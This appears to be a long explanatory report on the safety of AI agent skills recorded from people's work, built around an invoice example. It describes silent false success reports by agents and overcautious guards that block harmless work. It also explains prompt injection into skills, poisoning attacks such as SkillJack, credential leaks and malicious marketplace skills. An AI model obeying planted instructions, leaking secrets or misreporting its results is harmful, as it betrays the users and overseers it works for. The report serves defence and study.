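Another approach is to leave the skill unchanged and check the agent's actions before it takes them. Zhang and colleagues placed a second model, called a guard, between the agent and its tools. The guard received the original request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full details of the proposed action, but not the skill. It could only allow or block the action, and a block ended the run. If the guard failed or took too long, that counted as a block.

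The researchers tested the guard with Qwen3-30B:

| Measure | No skills | No skills, guard | Skills | Skills, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions, SafeAgentBench | 71.3% | 38.7% | 86.7% | 44.0% |
| Unsafe actions, AgentHarm | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.7% | 6.9% |
| Unsafe actions, LPS-Bench | 53.8% | 16.9% | 66.2% | 20.0% |
| Harmless accuracy, SafeAgentBench | 62.2% | 62.2% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| Harmless accuracy, AgentHarm | 69.2% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
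| Harmless accuracy, LPS-Bench | 50.8% | 50.8% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

For agents with skills, the guard cut the unsafe action rate by 23.8 to 46.2 points. Agents with both skills and a guard were safer than agents with neither, and slightly more accurate on harmless tasks. On AgentHarm, the guard removed all the extra risk from skills. On the other two benchmarks, skills still added 5.3 and 3.1 points to the unsafe action rate when the guard was on.

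Attack success fell even further on LPS-Bench, from 55.4% to 3.1%. But the agent still took an unsafe action in 20% of runs, so the guard often acted only after some harm had occurred.

The guard also stopped legitimate work. It lowered accuracy on harmless requests by an average of 5.8 points when the agents had skills, and by 10.4 points on AgentHarm when they didn't. If it stopped the invoice job after the seventh of twelve invoices, the bookkeeper would have to sort out a half-finished spreadsheet.

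A guard can do less damage if it explains its objection and lets the agent try another way. Mou, Xue and colleagues built such a guard in *ToolSafe* (2026). It reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average. It also improved the agents' completion of the user's real task by about 10% when outside text was written to mislead them.

The choice of guard also matters. In one of Mou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe steps but, judging by its accuracy, also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones. The guard they trained themselves caught about 315 of the unsafe steps and flagged about 64 safe ones. People who see a false alarm on most safe steps will probably start approving everything.

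The guard can be written as another skill, which needs no new software. Liu and colleagues tested a skill that described common dangers. When agents could choose whether to open it, it helped only a little, because an agent first had to suspect a problem. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate of unsafe behavior fell from 20.5% to 16.4%. Loading the skill every time lowered the rate to 7.2%. But across the four models tested, always loading it also made agents overcautious with 22.5% of a separate set of harmless skills, compared with 1.9% when loading was optional.

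None of these guards would likely catch the bookkeeper's original problem, because it isn't unsafe to email a $180 Northgate invoice to the manager or to leave a $1,150 Corley invoice in the spreadsheet. A guard like the one in the November study also couldn't apply the $500 rule, because its input includes the request and the actions but not the skill.

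## How can secrets or hostile instructions get into a skill?

Secrets can get into a skill when a recording captures them and the model copies them into the text. Hostile instructions can come from a page or file that the model reads while it writes or runs the skill, or from a skill that someone else made. Researchers have measured both problems in published skills, but apparently not in skills made from screen recordings.

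### Secrets in the recording

Suppose the supplier portal signs the bookkeeper out halfway through the recording. When the bookkeeper signs back in, the recording may capture the password. The model could write it into the first step of the skill, because the agent will need it to open the portal. A supplier's bank details could also end up in the text, and a pop-up message in the saved screenshots.

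The vendors mostly deal with this through warnings, like those described earlier about keeping secrets out of recordings. Anthropic also advises against writing passwords or access keys into any skill, since everyone who receives a copy can read them. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, which covers its earlier screen-capture feature, told users to pause it when they viewed anything they didn't want remembered. None of these warnings includes a figure for how often secrets get through.

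The best measurement comes from published skills. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, a random tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP. Of these, 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials, such as passwords and access keys, 437 through carelessness and 83 through malice. In 107 skills, the developer had written a secret directly into the files. One contained a login cookie, which keeps a user signed in to a website, so everyone who installed the skill also got the login.

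The most common fault was a script that printed secrets while it ran, usually because the developer had forgotten to remove a line used for testing. In an ordinary program, only the person running it might see that output, but an agent's harness passes it to the model, which may repeat it when someone asks.

The 3.1% isn't an estimate for recorded skills. A recording produces mostly written instructions, and only 16 of the 520 cases involved written instructions alone. On the other hand, these developers weren't working from a video of their own screens. Chen and colleagues also counted only credentials, not customer records or private messages.

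A leak is hard to undo once a skill has spread. After the researchers reported the problem, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with secrets in the files, but the secrets remained in more than 50 copies other people had made. If the bookkeeper finds a password in a skill that colleagues already have, changing the password is safer than only deleting it from the text.

#### Does redaction work?

Redaction software, such as the masking in Microsoft's Skill Recorder, looks for secrets and removes them. Docs.rs' *galdr 0.17.0* describes a small open-source recorder that also redacts the text of the skill and blocks the installation of any skill that still contains secrets. The recorder drops screenshots by default but leaves the raw recording unredacted.

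There appears to be no published test of how many secrets either tool misses. Secrets are hard to detect automatically. In the SkillsMP study, a first search for terms and patterns associated with credentials flagged about half of the skills (8,679 of 17,022), and most of those turned out to be harmless. A filter can recognize an access key with a standard prefix much more easily than a password made of ordinary words or a private remark about a supplier. The bookkeeper could keep secrets out more dependably by signing in before recording and searching the draft afterwards for names and account numbers.

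### Hostile text that becomes a step

Models don't reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an instruction in outside text, such as a web page or an email. For example, an invoice could include an instruction in small print for AI assistants to send copies of all invoices to an outside address.

If an agent obeys that line while reading the invoice, the harm may end with that run. But if a model obeys it while turning the recording into a skill, sending the copies could become a step that the agent repeats every week, even when no invoice contains the line. The agent would also have more reason to obey, because the instruction would be in its own SKILL.md and would stay there even if someone deleted the original invoice.

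Nobody seems to have measured how often secrets or hostile instructions get into skills made from recordings of people at work. The risk is inferred from experiments in which models wrote skills from records of agents' runs.

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave a skill-writing system called SkillX 65 artificial records that contained harmful actions described as ordinary work, such as sending data outside the company as a "backup". A judge model flagged 98.5% of the records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that SkillX made from them. The skills' names and descriptions helped hide the harm. In samples of 30 skills, the judge flagged 11 when it saw only the content and 3 when it saw the full skill.

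The researchers then compared the original records with the skills on 25 tasks. The harmful behavior appeared in 17 tasks when the agent had the records themselves and in 10 when it had only the skills. It still appeared in 8 after the researchers deleted the records. Hostile instructions were less effective as skills, but deleting the records they came from usually didn't remove their effect. These results come from one model and small samples, and the researchers only checked whether the system selected a harmful skill. No agent carried out the actions on a live service.

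In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on two other systems, which were harder to attack. The full harmful behavior entered the skill in three of nine attempts on one system and in none of nine on the other. Across this method and a second one, the two systems rejected 24 of 36 attempts outright.

Zhang and colleagues then got around this without harmful records. They chose successful runs in which a particular action had been appropriate and added notes attributing the success to that action. The skill-writing model included the action but left out the conditions that had made it appropriate, and the attack succeeded 95.71% of the time. An outsider could rarely choose and annotate the bookkeeper's recordings, but a model can leave out a condition without any attacker, as in the earlier example of the manager's login.

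A sound skill can also lead an agent to hostile text when it runs. Chen and colleagues ran 3,156 skills with fake credentials and placed hostile instructions in material the skills normally read, such as web pages. With 237 skills that had behaved normally on ordinary material, the agent exposed the credentials in at least one of three attempts.

#### Separating data from instructions

One defense is to mark outside text as data and train the model to ignore any instructions in it. This can help while an agent is reading an invoice, but it doesn't help once a hostile line is in SKILL.md, because everything there is supposed to be an instruction. For recorded skills, the model has to separate instructions from data earlier, when it writes the skill. It should take the steps from what the person did and said, and treat text on the screen only as data.

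A result in *SkillJack* supports this idea. A second system, Anything2Skill, made skills from 27 of the 65 harmful records when it read them in full, but from just 7 when it learned only from the user's own messages. The stricter setting also rejects one-off tasks, so it may simply have produced fewer skills of any kind.

It would also help to record where each step came from. The bookkeeper could then see that the step about sending copies came from the text of an invoice, not from anything done in the recording. Ying and colleagues recommend linking skills to their sources, so that removing a bad source prompts a review of every skill made from it, but they did not test this.

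#### Limiting what the agent can do

Limited permissions reduce the damage when the other defenses fail. Anthropic advises Cowork users not to give the agent access to sensitive files such as financial documents, and to let it work only on sites they trust. It recommends extra care with computer use, where Claude clicks and types directly, without the permission checks that apply to other tools. The bookkeeper can't keep financial documents from the agent, because the whole job consists of working with them. But if the email tool could send only to the manager, a step that sent invoices elsewhere would fail even if the agent tried to follow it.

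The tests in *SkillJack* suggest that such limits should apply to actions, not to the words that describe them. A monitor that looked for fixed signs of risky actions stopped every harmful result in 15 tasks with SkillX. Skills from Anything2Skill described similar actions in different words, and the same rules left the rate of harmful results at 85%. The rate fell to 20% only after the researchers saw the failures and added rules.

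### Skills from other people

The bookkeeper could download an invoice skill instead of recording the job, and change its threshold to $500. Everything else in the folder would still be as a stranger wrote it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Agent Skills in the Wild* that 26.1% of public skills have at least one vulnerability, a figure that is widely quoted. They collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analyzed the 31,132 left after removing duplicates, very short files and other unsuitable entries. Automatic rules and filters picked out suspicious skills, and a model then reviewed them.

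The study defines "vulnerability" broadly. It looks for 14 patterns, including instructions that manipulate the agent, ways of sending data out, access beyond what the task needs, and reliance on outside code. Some of the skills it counts are malicious, some are carelessly written, and others could be dangerous only in certain circumstances. For example, a skill counts if it installs another program without specifying the version, because a later version could be harmful. This was the most common pattern in a sample of 1,218 skills. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably tell these three kinds of skill apart.

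About 5.2% of the skills Liu and colleagues studied had patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent. On 200 skills that experts had labeled, 86.7% of their detection method's warnings were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. They estimate that 23% to 30% of skills are vulnerable. Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of a vulnerability as skills with only written instructions.

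Other studies give very different rates, mainly because they count different things. *Context Matters* (2026) found that five security scanners often gave different results on the registry Skills.sh, and all five flagged only 33 skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counted only skills whose malicious behavior the researchers had confirmed. On one marketplace, 814 skills looked suspicious and 21 proved malicious.

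| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | Any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| *Context Matters* | Skills on Skills.sh | A warning from at least one scanner | 19.29% |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 | Leaked credentials, by accident or on purpose | 3.1% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 25,187 | Confirmed malicious behavior | 0.08% |

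Attacks can come in bursts even when the average is low. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a copy of the marketplace ClawHub and found that attackers often upload many at once. Jiang and colleagues describe the ClawHavoc campaign, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a major marketplace and stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and passwords saved in browsers.

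#### How often do agents obey a hostile skill?

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that adds hostile instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills. It combines these instructions with ordinary tasks to make 202 test cases. The instruction is plainly harmful in 76 cases, such as one to delete the user's files. In the other 126, it could be acceptable in some offices, such as one to back up each document to an outside server.

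Attacks with plainly harmful instructions succeeded 8.5% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68.3% against GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the lowest and highest rates. Agents with no policy to guide them carried out between 41% and 79% of the instructions that depended on context. An instruction's position in the file made a large difference, so an attacker could raise the success rate by moving it. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instruction was hidden in a script than when it was written in SKILL.md, because models often ran scripts without reading them first.

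The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 155 cases built from 47 SkillsBench tasks. The user's request is always harmless, and the hostile material is in the skill or in files around it, such as scripts, notes and saved memories. A program looks for evidence of the unsafe action in what the agent did or left behind.

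The attacks succeeded in 15.5% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and 50.3% with GLM-5.1 in Codex. The harness also mattered, as GLM-5.1's rate was 33.5% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 in Codex completed 42.6% of tasks, the most of any combination, but the attacks succeeded in 41.8% of its cases.

Attacks that used misleading context, such as false examples or reference material, were the most successful, working in an average of 58.7% of cases, compared with 19.2% for attacks that tampered with how programs ran. Some attacks succeeded even though the agent finished the original task correctly.

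Both benchmarks start with a hostile instruction already in place and measure how often agents obey it, so their rates don't show how often a person who downloads a skill will encounter one.

#### Checking and restricting downloaded skills

A general warning to the agent is only a partial defense. In *Skill-Inject*, a policy that prohibited the hostile action cut the average attack success rate across three models from about 47% to 26%. In *SkillSafetyBench*, a written safety policy reduced successful attacks but also lowered the share of tasks completed. Separate runtime guardrails blocked several risky actions but did not reduce the overall rate of successful attacks.

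Models did better at screening skills before installation. Schmotz and colleagues found that the models approved between 88% and 99% of clean skills and rejected most of those with hostile instructions. However, many models also rejected skills whose unusual instructions the user's organization had explicitly allowed. A model can't determine whether an outside backup server belongs to the bookkeeper's firm unless someone supplies that information, and even then it may reject the skill.

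Knowing who published a skill helps, but a name alone is weak evidence that the skill is safe. Chen and colleagues found one piece of malicious code in 330 files across 70 code repositories, under 15 different skill names. Skills that are acceptable on their own can also be harmful when combined, according to *Dynamic Agent Skills*.

Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating every skill file as untrusted, giving it only the access its task needs, and requiring approval for actions that affect anything outside the agent's workspace. They did not test these measures together. A downloaded invoice skill, for example, would have access only to the portal and one spreadsheet, and the bookkeeper would approve each email before the agent sends it.

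## What changes when a skill runs on a schedule with nobody watching?

When a skill runs on a schedule, nobody is there to answer questions, approve actions or notice a mistake as it happens. The instructions are the same, but a fault can repeat on every run until someone looks at the results. The bookkeeper might schedule the invoice skill for Mondays at 9 a.m., check the spreadsheet for a month, and then stop opening it.

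### What starts a run

OpenAI has two scheduling systems. One is in Codex, where a scheduled job is called an automation. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Automations*, describes two kinds. A standalone automation starts fresh each time, while a thread automation returns to an existing conversation and keeps its context. Either can be set up to use a skill. An automation that works in a project folder runs only while the app is open and the folder is on the computer. This description dates from May 2026, a month before Record & Replay, so details may have changed.

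ChatGPT's scheduled tasks are separate from Codex automations. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, they can start at a set time or in response to an event in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. A Gmail task can respond to every new message, or only to those with a particular sender or subject. That would suit a firm whose suppliers email their invoices, but it also lets people outside the firm start a run. OpenAI doesn't mention skills in this guide, so a recorded skill may need a Codex automation instead.

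Tasks in Claude Cowork can run hourly, daily, on weekdays, weekly or on demand, and they can use installed skills. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, they run remotely, even when the user's computer is asleep. But if the user picks a folder on the computer, the task runs only while the computer is awake and the Claude app is open.

A recorded skill that worked at the bookkeeper's desk may be unable to reach a small supplier's portal when it runs in the cloud. A remote run works with files saved to the user's Claude account and with connectors, which link Claude to services such as email, but the portal may have no connector. Claude would then have to click through the portal on the screen, which Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes as a feature of the desktop app.

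Microsoft's Scout can start an automation at a set time or when a condition is met. Its "heartbeat" repeats one prompt at intervals of 15 minutes to two hours during working hours, according to Microsoft's preview documentation from June. In Copilot Cowork, the user asks for a schedule in an ordinary message. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* adds that Cowork can't open files stored on the user's device, so the bookkeeper would have to keep the spreadsheet in OneDrive or SharePoint.

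### What happens when a run needs approval

The systems differ most in how they handle an action that normally needs a person's permission:

| System | If an action needs approval | Where results appear |
|---|---|---|
| Codex automations (May 2026) | No prompt by default; a blocked action fails | Triage inbox, or the archive if there is nothing to report |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks (November 2026) | The task pauses until the user reviews the action | Scheduled page, with push or email notifications |
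| Claude Cowork (November 2026) | The task may wait, or finish without the tool | Scheduled page, with a separate session for each run |
| Scout heartbeat (June 2026) | The agent skips the action | Log of recent check-ins |
| Scout automations (June 2026) | Not stated | Run history |
| Copilot Cowork (June 2026) | The agent asks; Microsoft doesn't cover scheduled runs that get no answer | Task list, with statuses such as "Needs input" and "Failed" |

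Codex automations run inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on what the agent can access. Actions that need the network or another app fail in both the read-only setting and the middle setting, which allows changes within one folder. The invoice skill would therefore fail at its first step, signing in to the portal. A user who understands command-line tools can write rules that allow particular commands. The bookkeeper would more likely switch to full access, which lets Codex change files, run commands and use the network without asking.

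The bookkeeper might face a similar temptation in Claude Cowork. If the email connector is on "Always ask", the agent might enter all the rows and finish without sending anything to the manager. Changing the setting to "Always allow" could prevent this, but it also turns off a safeguard. When Cowork approves actions automatically, Claude first reviews each one and blocks those it considers unsafe. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, tools on "Always allow" skip this review unless the connector marks them as destructive. A person must still approve permanently deleting a file.

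Scout's heartbeat is stricter. It never puts private data in outgoing messages, so it presumably wouldn't email a supplier's invoice. When a user wants a schedule, though, Skill Recorder creates a Scout automation, and Microsoft doesn't say whether automations follow the same rule.

A run that stops for approval can also leave work half done. If ChatGPT pauses before the first email, the manager gets nothing until the bookkeeper notices the pending request. Pausing is safer than sending the wrong invoice, but only if someone reads the notifications.

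### A year of weekly runs

Suppose the invoice skill gets the whole job right in 98% of weekly runs, and that a failure in one week has no effect on the next. The chance of a year without a failure is 0.98 multiplied by itself 52 times, or 0.98⁵², which is about 35%. Small differences in the weekly rate have a large effect over a year:

| Success per run | Chance of a year without a failure | Average number of bad weeks |
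|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7% | 2.6 |
| 98% | 35% | 1.0 |
| 99% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99.8% | 90% | 0.1 |

Even 98% is hard to reach when a job has 12 invoices. If mistakes on different invoices are independent, the agent has to handle about 99.8% of them correctly, which allows roughly one mistake in 600. Under the same assumption, the small model in the laboratory-portal experiment, with 96.5% accuracy, would get only about 65% of 12-document batches entirely correct.

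The yearly calculation assumes that failures are unrelated. That is reasonable for an occasional misread amount, but not for a redesigned portal, which breaks this week's run and every later one until someone fixes the skill.

If all the failures came from changes like this, each lasted ten weeks before anyone noticed, and the skill still succeeded in 98% of runs over the long term, an average of 490 good runs would separate one ten-week failure from the next. A working skill would have about a 90% chance of getting through the year without a failure, much better than 35%. But when it did fail, it would mishandle ten batches in a row, or about 120 invoices. The bookkeeper also couldn't learn much from thirty good weeks about what will happen after the next redesign.

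The time it takes to notice a fault therefore matters as much as how often faults occur. If the bookkeeper checks the results after every fourth run, and the check always finds a lasting fault, the fault will affect one to four batches, with an average of 2.5 batches, or 30 invoices. Checking after every run limits the damage to 12 invoices.

### Drift in websites, files and rules

Drift is a change in a website, file format, model or business rule that makes a once-correct skill wrong. A fixed script usually stops when a button moves, and someone finds out. An agent may instead adapt to a change it should have reported.

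For example, the portal might start showing ten invoices per page. In a week with 12 invoices, the agent could download the ten it sees, add ten rows and report that the numbers match. The check in the sample skill's last step would find nothing wrong, because both numbers come from the same incomplete list. A better completion check uses a figure that the agent didn't produce:

```markdown
Before reporting, compare the number and total value of the new rows
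with the figures on the portal's summary page. If they differ, do not
email anyone. Report both sets of figures.
```

This would catch missing invoices and many misread amounts if the portal has a summary page. It wouldn't catch an invoice that the agent entered correctly but failed to send to the manager.

The spreadsheet can change too. If a colleague inserts a column for tax, a skill that refers to "the fourth column" could put amounts in the wrong place, while one that refers to the column headed "Amount" would probably keep working. The skill could also check for the expected headings before it writes anything, and stop if one is missing.

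Some changes never appear on the screen. If the manager raised the threshold to $750 or left the firm, the skill would keep using the old number or address, and every comparison with the portal would still pass. The simplest remedy is an expiry date. ChatGPT's task panel has a setting for when a recurring task ends, which is more dependable than an instruction in SKILL.md to stop after a certain date. When the task ends, the bookkeeper has to confirm the threshold and the recipient before restarting it. Three months would be sensible for a job that handles money, though the right period depends on how often the office's rules change.

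### When the model or the skill changes

A skill can also behave differently because a new model interprets it differently, and the owner of a scheduled task may not choose when the model changes. On July 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini from Codex on August 31 for people signed in with a ChatGPT account. In *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, OpenAI told users to update any scheduled tasks that relied on either model. Users had a month to see the notice, including those who had set up a weekly task and forgotten about it.

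OpenAI followed with an article, dated September 11 in its *Codex blog posts*, on revising skills for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. In a version posted on X, *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, Provencher argued that many people had accumulated long instructions to compensate for older models' weaknesses. Detailed recipes that used to help can now get in the way, and instructions that suit OpenAI's smaller models may constrain Astra too much. Provencher also warned that Astra follows boundaries closely and may stop where the user would have been happy for it to continue.

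OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also warns that Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in skills, and that unclear or conflicting ones may make it pause early. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing skills for this reason but gives no figures for how often such pauses happen.

The sample invoice skill ends with "If you cannot read an amount, stop and ask." If the third of twelve invoices is unreadable, one model might finish the other eleven and then ask about it, while another might stop there and wait for an answer. Both are reasonable readings of the instruction. In a watched run, the bookkeeper can answer in a few seconds, but on a schedule, stopping could delay the remaining nine invoices by a week. A scheduled version should include a more specific instruction: "If you cannot read an amount, leave it blank, mark the row CHECK, continue with the others and list the marked rows in your report."

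OpenAI suggests a prompt that could help someone who can't diagnose these pauses. It tells the model to name the skill file that made it stop, quote the instruction and explain how it applied. The bookkeeper would then know which instruction to fix.

Other suggestions in the same guide need more care. One sample prompt tells the model to favor action and continue until the job is complete, unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. A model might not treat an email to the manager as either, although the bookkeeper can't take it back. Another sample suits this job better because the model does all the preparation first and leaves approval as the final step.

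Provencher's last suggestion, to have Astra itself audit the instructions, would also be risky if the bookkeeper didn't read the changes. In the rewriting experiments described earlier, models tended to drop material like the $500 rule. Astra probably doesn't need a list of clicks to find the Invoices page, so the bookkeeper can delete that list and keep the threshold, the recipient and the rule about duplicates.

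A scheduled run can also rewrite skills. One of OpenAI's sample automations reads the past day's sessions and updates any personal skills that caused problems. It works from records of real use, which are better evidence than the models in those experiments had. But a bookkeeper who turned it on could find on Monday that the instructions that worked last week had changed. The bookkeeper could ask for proposed changes instead, and keep a dated copy of the skill to go back to.

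### Actions that happen twice

Suppose the agent adds a row for a $910 invoice, emails it to the manager, and then loses its connection before it can report. The bookkeeper sees a failed run and starts it again. Each Claude Cowork run is a new session, and a standalone Codex automation also starts fresh, so the second run may have no record of the first except what it can find in the spreadsheet, the portal and the mailbox.

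The sample skill includes a rule to skip any invoice already listed in the spreadsheet, which prevents a second row and a second email in the example above. But if the connection had failed after the agent added the row and before it sent the email, the same rule would have made the second run skip the invoice, and the manager would never have received an email about it.

The spreadsheet therefore needs a separate record of each action. The bookkeeper could add a column called "Sent to manager" and have the agent enter the date after sending each email. On a second run, the agent would send emails only for rows with a large amount and no date. If a run failed after the agent sent an email but before it entered the date, the next run could send a duplicate, which the manager can easily ignore.

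For a payment, the priorities are reversed, because paying a supplier twice is usually worse than paying a day late. The agent should mark the payment as started before it sends the request. If a later run finds a payment marked as started but not confirmed, it should leave it to a person. Some payment services accept a unique reference with each request and ignore any repeat with the same reference, which is safer than relying on the agent's notes.

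Duplicates can also come from colleagues sharing a task. When someone shares a ChatGPT scheduled task, the recipient gets a separate copy that runs under their own account. If two people in the office schedule the invoice task, the manager could get everything twice. Later corrections don't reach existing copies, so one colleague's task could keep using a $500 threshold after the other had changed theirs to $750.

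### Runs that never happen

A missed run is easy to overlook because it produces no output. A task may fail to run because the computer it depends on is switched off. ChatGPT may also pause inactive tasks, and it pauses a task when the user archives or deletes its chat, so clearing out old chats could stop a task that sends weekly invoices.

Some schedulers try to make up for missed runs. When the desktop version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts or the computer wakes, the app checks for runs missed in the last seven days. It does one catch-up run for the most recent missed time and discards the older ones, so a daily task that missed six days runs once. Anthropic warns that a task scheduled for 9 a.m. could run at 11 p.m., and suggests writing the prompt with that in mind.

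A late run can make the invoice skill miss invoices, because it downloads only those "from the past seven days". Suppose the skill runs on Monday the 1st, misses Monday the 8th because the computer is off, and catches up on Wednesday the 10th. The late run goes back only to the 3rd, so it misses any invoice that arrived between the run on the 1st and the 3rd. The next regular run, on the 15th, goes back to the 8th and covers two days a second time. After a two-week absence, the gap would be longer.

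The skill can avoid this by looking back 30 days each week and using the spreadsheet to skip invoices it has already handled. The extra checking takes a little time and money, but absences shorter than about three weeks would not leave a gap.

Catching up doesn't help if the task has stopped for good, and an agent that isn't running can't send an alert. The bookkeeper could have the skill email the manager every Monday, even if the message is only "No invoices over $500 this week." A Monday without an email would then be a warning, as long as the manager knows to expect one.

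### Runs that report success

A silent failure is a run that ends with a wrong result and reports success. Every failure described so far can become one. For example, if the portal's layout changes and the agent finds no invoices, it may conclude that there was nothing to do. Codex archives runs that have nothing to report, so a broken skill could look like several weeks without invoices. Users can filter the inbox to show all runs, but they have to think to do it. It is safer to have the skill report the number of invoices after every run, even when it is zero.

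Somebody reads the output of many scheduled tasks and may spot a mistake. The examples for general users in OpenAI's *Automations* (2026) include a morning brief and a weekly review. But the invoice skill's spreadsheet changes and emails take effect whether or not anyone reads the report. The manager sees only the emails that arrive, so a skill that follows the Northgate rule could leave out a $1,150 invoice without anyone noticing.

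A useful log would cover the invoices that the agent didn't send as well as those it did:

| Invoice | Amount | Sent to manager | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corley | $1,150 | No | Not from Northgate |
| Northgate | $180 | Yes | From Northgate |

The bookkeeper can see the error from the first three columns without any technical knowledge, and can check those columns against the portal and the sent mail. The reasons come from the model and may not reflect how it made each decision.

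Codex can also send technical logs of prompts, approval decisions and tool results to a monitoring system, according to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*. As of March 2026, this was off by default, and turning it on meant editing a configuration file and setting up a system to receive the data. A company's IT department could use these logs to reconstruct a bad run, but a bookkeeper working alone is better off keeping a log in an extra sheet in the workbook.

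Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Automations as Lightweight CI*, warns that when an automation reports the same unfixed problem every day, the team learns to ignore the whole inbox. If the invoice report always lists three harmless warnings, the bookkeeper will probably miss a fourth that matters. The report should begin with anything that differs from the portal's figures or needs a decision, and put the routine totals below.

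Microsoft and others still expect a person to check the results. Microsoft tells people with personal accounts to watch Copilot Cowork's results closely, especially for payments and messages to others, and makes them responsible for what it does on their behalf. Dartmouth College's guide, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, recommends starting scheduled tasks with low-risk work such as summaries and reviewing the results after each run. This is sound advice, but reviewing takes up some of the time that the schedule saves. Someone who reviews 12 rows and two emails each Monday still saves most of the work, but the schedule saves little if they have to redo every comparison.

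### Limits that hold when the skill is wrong

A serious incident in February 2026 involving Cline, an AI coding assistant, shows what can happen when an unattended agent has too much access. Cline is distributed through npm, a public registry of software packages. According to Vaughan, an automated AI workflow was sorting the issues, such as bug reports, that people submitted to the project. Text in an issue let an attacker run commands on the system that builds and tests the software. The attacker then tampered with files that the system had stored for reuse, misused its credentials and published a package.

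The incident did not involve a skill from any of the three recorders described earlier, which all came out later, in the summer of 2026. It was also a deliberate attack on a software pipeline, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary office runs go wrong. But an invoice task that starts whenever an email arrives would share some of its features. An outsider could start the run and supply text for the agent to read, the agent would have access to the firm's accounts, and nobody would be watching.

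One defense is to check each action before it happens, as the guards discussed earlier do. Another is to set fixed limits on what the agent can do. These limits work best outside the skill, as with the earlier example of an email tool that can send only to the manager. Similarly, a bank or payment service that blocks any transfer over $1,000 from the agent's account will stop the agent from paying $11,400 after misreading $114.00. The bookkeeper may need an administrator's help to set these limits, but only once.

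For email, an easier remedy is to have the skill save each message to the manager as a draft, with the invoice attached. On Monday morning the bookkeeper would compare the two drafts with the log before sending them, and could catch a duplicate, a wrong recipient or a small Northgate invoice. In Claude Cowork, this works without weakening the safeguards if the email connector has separate tools for drafting and sending, because the bookkeeper can allow drafting and keep sending on "Always ask".

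Drafts don't help with an invoice that the agent overlooked, because there is no draft for it. To catch it, the bookkeeper still needs the comparison with the portal's figures. Drafts also don't help if the bookkeeper starts sending them without reading them, which becomes more likely after months of correct drafts. Once a month, before opening the drafts, the bookkeeper could list the large invoices directly from the portal and check that list against the drafts.

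## Can people who do not read code check what a skill will do?

People who don't read code can catch some errors in a skill, but studies of similar tasks suggest that they will miss many and still feel confident. They seem to do better when they try a specific case from their own work than when they judge whether a description sounds reasonable. No published study appears to have tested people on skills they recorded themselves, so the evidence comes from people who checked AI-written code, data analyses and web research.

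### The case for review by the maker

The invoice skill consists mostly of ordinary sentences about a job the bookkeeper knows well. If one of them is an instruction to email every Northgate invoice to the manager, the bookkeeper can spot the mistake without knowing how to program. An outside expert might read the same sentence and see nothing wrong.

Vendors rely on users to check what a skill will do. OpenAI calls its recorded skills inspectable and editable. Snowflake, a data company, lets business users make skills by answering questions and promises them, "You stay in control." Its agent drafts the skill and saves it only after the user has reviewed and confirmed the draft.

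Some evidence suggests that knowing the job matters more than knowing how to code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, and people in other jobs had a rate of 29%. The difference was larger for knowledge of the task, with people whom Claude rated as novices succeeding in 15% of sessions and those rated intermediate or above in 28% to 33%. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python still counts as an expert if they can state exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce.

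These figures are weaker evidence about whether users catch errors. Claude judged both expertise and success by reading the conversations, and a user's explicit approval could count as proof of success. If a bookkeeper thanked the agent for a skill with the wrong rule, that conversation might therefore have counted as a success. The people in other jobs had chosen to use a coding tool, so they may be more technical than most of their colleagues.

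### What the text may not show

People may never read the skills they make, because all three recorders let them save or install a skill without opening its full text. Even a careful reader can have trouble telling which invoices count as large if the only instruction in SKILL.md is "run the script to find large invoices," because the $500 threshold is then in the code.

Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, looked at how much public skills tell their readers. A program searched 878 cybersecurity skills for four kinds of information:

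| Information in SKILL.md | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| What the skill needs, such as inputs and tools | 92.1% |
| What it produces | 63.0% |
| Its limits | 51.4% |
| An example | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

Wen then tried to work out a simple first check for each of six skills that came with scripts. The one skill with a sample result was easy to check from its text. For the other five, Wen had to read the code to find details such as the right command or the expected file format. The search looked only for typical words and headings, and cybersecurity skills are more technical than an invoice skill. Wen notes that a study with real users is still needed.

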